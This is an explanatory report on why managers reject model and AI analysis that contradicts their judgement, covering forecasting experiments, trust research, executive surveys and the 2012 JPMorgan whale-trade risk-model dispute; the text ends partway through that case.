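# Why managers reject AI analysis that contradicts their judgement, and how risk teams can build justified trust in it

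## When an analysis and an experienced manager disagree

Companies, banks and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate losses, score borrowers and suppliers, forecast sales and search documents for signs of trouble. The results sometimes contradict the existing views of the managers who receive them. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for more than seventy years, and they now use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing human judgement over an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm does better. Many rejections do not fit that definition because the evidence is missing or favours the manager.

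Suppose that the risk team of a food company reports a 30% chance that the company's main packaging supplier will deliver late next quarter. The figure comes from a model, which here means any method that turns data into an estimate or a recommendation, from a simple formula to machine learning (software that fits its own rules to past data). At anything above 20%, the model's recommendation is to hire a second supplier. The purchasing director has dealt with this supplier for fifteen years, thinks it the safest on her list, and was about to sign a longer contract with it alone. There are four likely reasons for the gap:

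- The model is wrong. The supplier changed its invoicing software in the spring, a batch of invoices went out late, and the model treats late invoices as a sign of distress.
- The director is wrong. Her fifteen good years were years of cheap energy, and the supplier's costs have since doubled.
- They answer different questions. The model estimates the chance that any delivery comes more than five days late, while the director is thinking about whether the supplier will go bankrupt.
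- The director has private information, a relevant fact that she knows and the model lacks. The supplier's owner told her last week that a new investor is putting in money.

If she signs anyway, her decision is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from a model's recommendation. Signing is sensible if the late invoices misled the model or if the investor's money is real, but expensive if energy prices have ruined the supplier's finances. The model's output and the director's judgement may not conflict if they concern different questions, since a supplier can be solvent and still often be late.

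### What a risk team brings to management

A risk team identifies, measures and reports an organisation's risks and questions the people who take them. It seldom makes the final decision. For example, the purchasing director signs the supply contract and the head of lending approves the loan. The risk team gives them an estimate, explains it, and objects when it sees reason to.

AI now produces some of the analysis that risk teams supply. The most familiar output is a score for a single case, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. A model can also forecast a total, such as the loss that a portfolio of investments might suffer on a bad day, or flag a few documents among a great many. RepRisk, which sells data on corporate misconduct, reports in *AI alone isn't enough* (2026) that it processes 2.5 million documents a day from more than 175,000 sources, and that its analysts' decisions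 feed back into the models. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, adds summaries, draft reports and answers to questions.

These outputs fail in different ways, so the team has to check each differently. Once the loans have run their course, it can check the default scores for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 9 in 100 of the loans rated at 9% should default. Misconduct alerts may be false alarms, or may miss real cases. A written summary may contain an invented fact in a fluent sentence, and a reader has to go back to the documents to find it.

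This work is called validation, which means checking a model before and during use to confirm that it does its job and to find out where it fails. The team also interprets the model's output, deciding what it means, what it leaves out and what follows for the decision. Noticing that "late" and "bankrupt" are different events takes interpretation, and more data about the packaging supplier would not have replaced it. A manager at the investment firm LGT Capital Partners, quoted by RepRisk, says that AI helps to collect and structure data there, while people make the final assessments.

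### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic comparison between two ways of forecasting what a person will do. As Grove and Meehl later described them, one uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table to get a probability, and the other relies on a conclusion that a human judge reaches informally, in their head.

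Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from academic success to reoffending and violence. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues compared the two methods across 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

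Formulas, then, usually match or outperform experts, but they don't always outperform them. Kahneman and Klein note that the formulas were still often wrong, though less often than the clinicians.

Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same result. In a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only the clinician's own weightings, but applied them the same way every time.

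Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The "broken leg" has since become shorthand for private information that overturns a forecast. The example is persuasive because it requires so little judgement: anyone can verify the fracture, the equation plainly has no term for it, and it will almost certainly keep the professor at home. The purchasing director's news about the investor might qualify if she can show a signed agreement. Her sense that the supplier's managers seem relaxed would not qualify, because nobody knows how relaxed managers relate to late deliveries, and she may be double-counting something the payment record already shows.

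### When experience deserves weight

Most experienced judgement is less clear-cut than the broken leg case. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues have a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

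Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who interviewed them found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts Philip Tetlock followed in a long study forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, and more years in the job would not have helped them.

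An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he could predict the candidates' performance after learning this.

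Risk teams can use the conditions to judge which of the purchasing director's opinions are likely to be reliable. She places orders every week and learns within days whether they arrived. Over fifteen years she has plausibly learned to read signs that no database records, such as a vague answer on the telephone or an unfamiliar name on the paperwork. Her view on next week's delivery deserves serious consideration, even when it contradicts a model with a decent record.

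But a manager can make a decision often and still learn little from it. Loan officers decide every day, yet Kahneman and Klein name approving personal loans as a task in which algorithms should replace human judgement. Few borrowers default, so the warning signs are weak and hard to learn. The feedback is also poor, because a default may come years after the approval and the officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

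Feedback can also mislead. The standard example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. Similarly, a credit manager who cuts off a struggling customer on a hunch, and then sees the customer fail, could take the failure as proof that the hunch was right when the cutoff helped cause it.

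A rare crisis is harder for everyone. An executive may live through two or three severe credit crunches in a career, each with a different cause, and afterwards people still argue about which decisions helped. Skill from ordinary years does not automatically carry over. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor can be very good with hard data such as unpaid customer bills but much weaker at spotting fraud.

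A crisis also tends to make the model unreliable, because it takes away two things an algorithm needs, among others: a body of similar past cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. If the director and the model disagree about what a collapse of the whole packaging market would do to the company, there is little reason to defer to either. It is then more useful to discuss assumptions, such as which plants would stop and how long the stock would last. Both psychologists endorse the premortem as a method for such plans. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down why, and read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. This brings out doubts that people usually suppress once an organisation has committed itself.

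### Trust, reliance and justified trust

Engineers who study how people work with machines distinguish trust from reliance, which managers and risk teams often treat as one thing when they talk about "trust in AI". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so a manager relies on a model when she acts on its output, whether or not she says she trusts it.

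Trusting a system and relying on it often go together, but other factors also affect whether people rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic system but work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. A loan officer may doubt a score but follow it because the bank's rules require it.

People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the mills could have gained from them. Lee and See follow earlier researchers in calling the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. They add that people's trust should also differ between better and worse systems, and between functions of the same system. A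 director who either trusts or distrusts AI as a whole fails to make these distinctions, since the same software may be reliable for predicting next week's deliveries but useless for predicting next year's bankruptcies.

To establish what makes trust well founded, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start by requiring people to state what they trust a model to do, which they call a contract. A loan officer might trust a credit score to rank applicants by risk without trusting it to treat all groups fairly. A contract can also cover accuracy on only some kinds of case. If a user can tell which kinds a model gets right, she has good reason to trust it on those, even if it answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time overall.

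Trust is warranted, on this account, when the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. The test is whether the trust would fall if someone made the model worse. A manager might trust a forecasting tool because its screens look professional. A generous budget may have paid for both good screens and good forecasts, but if someone made the forecasts worse, the screens and her trust would stay the same. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the tool is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of matching what the system can do, without being warranted.

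From here on, justified trust means trust that rests on evidence of how reliable a model is for the task and that would fall if the evidence worsened. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring this second condition by recording how much people trust a model, changing its real quality, for instance by handicapping it, and recording their trust again. A risk team could run a mild version by showing managers the results of a good model and a deliberately weakened one, and seeing whether they treat the two differently.

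A person can find evidence that a model is reliable in its reasoning, if she understands it and it matches her idea of how to make such a decision, or in its record on cases like those it will face. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

If a model reaches an unwelcome conclusion through reasoning that a manager considers unsound, explaining that reasoning more clearly may only harden her objection, and she could be right to object. The model's track record can give her a reason to trust it even if she disagrees with its reasoning, provided that the test cases resemble future ones and the measure of success captures what the company cares about.

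Understanding a model's reasoning can mean either following an interpretable model or reading a post-hoc explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A small decision tree, for example, applies a short series of yes-or-no tests. For an opaque model, a separate method or a text generator can produce a post-hoc explanation of the output, but this explanation may not match what the model computed.

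### Whether executives distrust AI

Recent surveys give a mixed picture of whether managers do reject AI analysis, and several come from companies with something to sell.

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers below executive rank and 16.3% of individual contributors, who manage nobody. The sample included 503 executives, so chance alone could shift their figure by about four percentage points either way. The two-point difference between executives and managers therefore means little, but the gap between executives and individual contributors is far too wide to be due to sampling chance.

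As a publisher, Charter has an interest in surprising findings about work because they bring it attention. A bigger limitation is that it questioned only people who said they use AI at work, which leaves out anyone who rejects it altogether. Even in this group, about two thirds of the executives did not put AI above their own judgement.

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output for errors before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, says this is because executives are less afraid that they will lose their job over a mistake. His explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess.

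An earlier survey by SAP is consistent with Charter's headline figure. SAP sells business software, so it gains from executives' confidence in AI. *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that about 74% of the executives surveyed were more confident in AI than in colleagues or friends for business advice, and 44% said they defer to its reasoning over their own insights.

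The financial executives RepRisk surveyed with the research firm Oxford Economics sound more cautious. *Why AI-related conduct risk is reshaping the business agenda* (Mihailescu Cichon, 2026), a paid article, reports that 35% trust data produced by AI alone for material investment and risk decisions, while 67% trust "hybrid" data that combines machine processing with human analysis. False alarms and missed cases worried 66% of them when AI worked alone, and 25% when people were also involved.

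RepRisk sells hybrid data, and Mihailescu Cichon is one of its executives, so the result also promotes its product. The survey question covered only the methods of outside data providers. The respondents were 513 senior executives at firms that already buy such data, and 73% said their providers use the hybrid method, so many were rating what they had already chosen. RepRisk's *The Business Conduct Risk Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) states that data produced by humans alone also met broad scepticism, so the finding does not amount to a dislike of machines.

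Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, has the opposite interest, because its products look more necessary if executives are too confident. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% of the executives surveyed were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and that 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. The confidence question concerned AI output in annual reports, according to FM Magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, and practitioners were less confident, at 76%. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits the 84% into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were somewhat confident.

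The two figures add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the executives must have been confident in unreviewed output while knowing of errors that had escaped. This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, although it looks careless. The survey figures don't include an error rate, and an executive might know of one error in a thousand pages.

Some business leaders still distrust AI. In KPMG's *Q1 2025 AI Pulse Survey* (2025), 35% of the US business leaders questioned named personal trust in generative AI as a challenge to their plans that year. The survey had a small sample of 130, and KPMG is a consultancy that sells advice on such concerns.

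All of these figures record what people say. Peck notes that Charter's survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice in consequential decisions, and the same is true of the other surveys. "AI" also means different things in different surveys: advice on a work decision, a feed of misconduct data, or text in an annual report. The same executive could prefer a chatbot's advice to a colleague's, insist on human analysts for misconduct data, and still reject a loss estimate that contradicts fifteen years of experience. To learn what people do when a forecast contradicts their experience, researchers have to give them one and record what they choose.

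## Experiments in which people abandon a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which made its title a common term, reports an experiment that paid people for choosing the right forecaster. In a university laboratory, 361 people, on average in their early twenties, played the role of a business school's admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of a series of past students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then predicted the student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect, the first employer's prestige and career success two years after graduation. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts, so participants had no information about a student that the model lacked.

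The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups, which differed in what they saw before choosing a forecaster:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true result side by side.

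Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to make one choice for all ten.

The model forecast better than the participants, but its forecasts were still not good. In the paid rounds, they were off by 22.1 percentiles on average, compared with 26.6 for the participants' forecasts. Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on oneself.

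Across the paper's studies, most people bet on the model when they knew nothing about its performance, but most of those who had seen it perform chose to bet on the human. The published test statistics imply that, in the admissions study, the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower in the model-and-human group than among people who had not seen the model perform. The gap was about 24 points when new participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and about 13 and 16 points in two online studies where people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In those two online studies, the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

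The model-and-human group is the best test of algorithm aversion because its members had evidence about both forecasters, whereas people in the model group had no record of their own to compare. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters across the paper's five studies, 83% saw the model do better in the practice rounds. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at these people, the drop in use of the model remained in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but was no longer statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

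Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to get the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Those who had watched both forecast lowered these estimates to about 16 and 9, which were still far too high. Watching the model lowered confidence in it to about the level of confidence in the human, and most people who were equally confident in both then made the mistake of choosing the human.

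### The effect of being allowed to adjust

The same researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). They asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could use the model only if they accepted its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people recruited online, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a model that missed by about 80 bikes.

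| Task and setting | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Maths scores, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bikes) |

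Nearly as many people chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, although a change of 2 can do very little for a forecast that misses by 17.5. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall because more of them used it. A third study let people choose their method for a second round of forecasts. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left it alone missed by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who adjusted without limit missed by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Adjusting the model therefore did not detectably improve its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the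 model's forecasts worse, but argue that this may be acceptable if it gets people to use the model.

The right to adjust forecasts therefore increased acceptance of the model. That is useful if the model is good, but being allowed to adjust a model is not evidence of its quality. In a supplementary experiment, the same right raised the share of people willing to use another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the algorithm. The experiments did not test whether people would also accept a bad model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. They plausibly would, so a risk team that wants to win managers over this way should validate the model first.

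The bicycle study gives some support for letting people adjust a model's predictions. Of the 280 participants, 68 had a smaller average error than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Luck must account for some of these successes, since each person made only 20 predictions. As a group, people who could change the predictions freely missed by an average of 100 bikes, a larger error than the model's.

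A tight limit also stops managers from correcting a forecast enough when they do have private information. An allowance of two points would be too small for a forecaster who has just heard about the professor's broken leg.

### Why people turn away from the model

The original experiments suggest that people tolerate errors less from a model than from a person. In the admissions study, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6, while seeing the human's larger errors left confidence in the human at about 2.6. The other studies showed a similar pattern, and confidence in the human fell significantly in only one of the four. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief gives people a reason to forgive a person's errors,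 though the researchers did not test whether it drove the choice of forecaster.

A wish for control would explain why people accepted the maths model once they could change it slightly, and why the size of the change hardly mattered. It can't explain why seeing the model err still put participants off it when they chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, since neither option gave them any control.

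Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another cause in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020). In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

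This can favour an erratic forecaster. Suppose the pain of an error equals the square root of its size. A model that always misses by 5 causes pain of √5, or about 2.2. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half causes average pain of half of √20, which is the same. A person who feels errors this way would be indifferent between the two, although the human's average error is 10, twice the model's.

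According to *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, participants who compared two models with the same average performance preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. They also became more likely to choose their own judgement over the algorithm as the task became less predictable, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. This is a problem for risk teams, who mostly forecast unpredictable things.

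It makes sense to prefer a forecaster that is occasionally perfect but has larger average errors in a contest that rewards only exact answers, but not when larger errors do more harm. A company that overestimates demand pays to store every unsold unit, and a bank that badly underestimates a loss may not survive.

The earlier airline data suggest that the hope of making a perfect forecast is only part of the explanation. Participants generally thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among those who thought this, only 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

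People may also hold an algorithm to a standard that they don't apply to themselves. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which participants stuck with human forecasts once they learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they expected it to beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst interprets this as people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. A purchasing director who rejects a model because it is wrong one time in three cannot justify preferring her own judgement unless she knows how often she is wrong.

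### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not yet seen a model fail are often quite willing to listen to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The weight on the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

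If someone first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and settles on 149, the weight given to the advice is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. All participants received the same number as advice, but some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when it came from the algorithm and 30% when it came from people. They also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one person would find another (38% against 26%). When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, the academics on average expected participants to favour the human advice.

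Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments, but didn't show participants how the forecasters had performed. Of those who chose between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% of those who chose between it and their own estimate. This fits the earlier finding that people readily back a model before they see it err. It also shows that part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion.

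Even people who prefer algorithms may use them too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm averaged 314 people's guesses, so participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted its answer, but they gave it a weight of only 34%. They gave one randomly chosen person's guess a weight of 24%, when about 50% would have been best.

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and how likely three events were, including new sanctions over a cyber attack and the start of Britain's formal exit from the European Union. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the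 advice came from the algorithm.

The professionals' behaviour looks more like resistance to advice in general than aversion to algorithms. The evidence that this resistance made them less accurate comes from only three forecasts, and one piece of advice was badly wrong. It gave cyber sanctions a 12% chance, but they came two days before the end of the year. Still, an expert who discounts all advice will also discount a good model, and geopolitics hardly meets the conditions for skilled intuition.

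Differences in the task may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and also saw no need for personal treatment, though this preference was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

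According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, even if it performs as well as a doctor. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) attributes this resistance to people seeing themselves as unique and doubting that AI can understand their situation.

Managers apply the belief in uniqueness to the case rather than to themselves. The purchasing director, for example, thinks that her supplier is unlike the others in the data. The 2015 paper has some evidence on this kind of belief. Participants rated humans better than the model at treating each student individually, but did not rate them better at doing so for US states. These ratings were exploratory, and nobody tested whether they led participants to reject the model. The purchasing director's belief can also be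 correct, if she has private information about the supplier.

The meta-analysis has two limits as evidence about algorithm aversion. Coders, rather than the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so we can't tell from it what any participant was thinking. It also counts cases in which people thought the AI performed worse, and in those cases choosing the human is sensible. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, recognise "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. This report does not count such a preference as aversion.

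The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which executives say they trust AI. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 76,142 participants in consumer studies and finds a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It concludes that resistance varies by context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

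### Experiments on management tasks

In the usual experiment, people make their own forecast and then decide whether to give it up. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that this measures attachment to one's own work as well as aversion to algorithms. To test this, they gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and asked them to use these to prepare a forecast for a superior.

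When their own work was not involved, participants showed very little aversion to algorithms. But they were more likely to notice a forecaster's better record if the forecaster was human, and an algorithm had to beat the other source by a wider margin than a human did before they saw it as better. The trust participants reported did not affect how much they used a forecast. An explanation helped a little, about equally for humans and algorithms.

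These results suggest that a risk team should display the model's record prominently beside the human's. Even that may not be enough, because participants acted on their view of a human forecaster's performance but not on their view of an algorithm's. The design also leaves out the conflict that matters most here, between a model and a manager's existing view. A manager whose experience contradicts a model has usually formed her view already, perhaps over many years, and her attachment to it is part of the problem.

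People may also avoid disagreeing with a model by never asking for its advice. Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula describe an experiment on this in FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*. Participants played a manager choosing among three machines or three job candidates, using five comparable criteria, and could buy advice from an algorithm. About 50% bought it for the machine but only about 20% for the job candidate, which fits the meta-analysis's finding about personal treatment. Almost 80% of those who bought the advice took it into account.

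Giving people five reasons why the company's management thought the algorithm's advice useful raised requests for that advice in the hiring task almost to the level of the machine task, where the reasons made no difference. A more technical explanation of the algorithm had a smaller effect. Like the right to adjust, the five reasons made people more willing to use the algorithm without telling them how often it was right.

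Bohlen and colleagues tested a fuller explanation in the bicycle study. Half the participants saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and the other inputs each affected the model's predictions. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, and the researchers estimated that a reliable test of the effect on accuracy would need about 1,300 people. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they began, so the result is little evidence about the effect of explaining a particular prediction that a manager disputes.

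### What students and online workers can show about executives

Most participants in these experiments were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Random assignment makes it fairly clear that seeing a model err led these groups to use it less, but the results don't show what share of executives would abandon a better model.

The evidence on professionals is mixed. The national security staff ignored advice more than the public did, while the practitioners in Kotzian and colleagues' study showed hardly any aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for their predictions, and says that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

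The experiments also differ from management in two ways that using more experienced participants would not fix. First, participants had the same facts as the model. This makes it easy to call their rejection of the model a mistake, but it rules out a manager's best reason for overriding one, which is knowing something it doesn't. Second, participants had to commit to one forecaster for a whole series of cases, while managers usually see an output and then decide what to do with it. In the maths experiment, one group did see each of the model's forecasts before giving their own, and their forecasts were within 8 percentiles of the model's on average. The difference was 19 percentiles for people who had to choose between the model and themselves and made their own forecasts without seeing the model's.

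The stakes were also small, from under a dollar to about ten dollars, and every participant earned more by being accurate. An executive, by contrast, may have already defended a position in front of colleagues and may lose money or standing if the model turns out to be right.

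## JPMorgan in 2012: a loss estimate dismissed as "garbage"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that a small group of its staff made in London. Weeks before the largest of those trades, one of the bank's risk models had estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a very bad year, and a risk manager had called the result "garbage". The models in this case were conventional risk models, not machine learning, but the case shows how managers treated model output when they had a great deal to lose. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

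The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank did not need for other purposes. They traded credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a company defaults. The London portfolio included positions on both sides. Its net face value, the amount of debt the contracts covered, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

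### A bad day and a very bad year

Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets. JPMorgan used a 95% version, so losses should have exceeded the estimate on about 5 trading days in 100. According to the government's lead examiner at the bank, JPMorgan calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days is almost exactly the loss exceeded on 5% of days.

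The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in severely stressed markets. JPMorgan's head of model development described it as a worst case at 99% confidence, meaning that losses should exceed the estimate in only 1 year in 100. The bank began calculating the measure in 2011, after new international banking rules introduced it.

Both measures fed into the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky holdings more heavily than safe ones. Regulators use this total to set how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, so a higher risk figure raised the bank's capital requirement even if no loss followed. Value at risk also had a limit, and traders who exceeded it were supposed to cut their positions or get special permission.

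### The unwelcome figure

On 4 January 2012 the Comprehensive Risk Measure for the London portfolio was $1.966 billion. It rose to $2.344 billion on 11 January and $3.154 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. When the calculations resumed, the measure for the 22 February positions was $6.3 billion, about 3.2 times the 4 January figure.

Peter Weiland, the investment office's senior market risk officer, received this result on 2 March and replied that such a loss would be "very difficult for us to imagine". He then passed the warning to Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the London traders and was responsible for the portfolio, and told him that the numbers "look like garbage as far as I can tell". Weiland later told investigators that he had meant "unreliable".

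Weiland also asked why the figure was so high. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the new head of the bank's central model group, answered on 7 March that the portfolio had changed, not the model. The traders had added $33 billion of positions between January and February, an amount Weiland's colleagues had confirmed. A charge of roughly 10% on the new positions accounted for the rise of about $3 billion. Venkatakrishnan acknowledged that he still had to persuade the investment office that the model was sound.

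Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, forwarded this explanation to her London managers with the comment "Not consistent with your take". Martin-Artajo replied that the $33 billion was wrong and that the measure did not cover the kind of position the traders had added. He said work would continue "until we can understand how to improve the number".

Patrick Hagan, the office's lead quantitative analyst, attacked the mathematics and called it "madness" to hope that the model was valid for risks at the 1-in-1,000 level. When the central group defended the model, Hagan proposed sorting positions between two calculations in whatever way gave the lowest total, since banks had some freedom to choose which calculation applied to each position. Colleagues warned him not to put such ideas in emails, but by the end of March the bank had let him design the initial split.

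The traders meanwhile kept buying, and made their largest purchases in the second half of March. On 23 March, Drew ordered them to stop. The office's reports showed a loss of $719 million for the first quarter. The bank later found that the traders had overvalued their positions, and it added another $660 million to that loss. The losses kept growing and passed $6.2 billion in December.

### The welcome figure

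The investment office had already faced another unwelcome risk figure that winter. On 16 January its value at risk exceeded its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and the traders did not have to sell anything. The email asking for their approval said that a new model would soon cut the office's value at risk by 44%. Dimon told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

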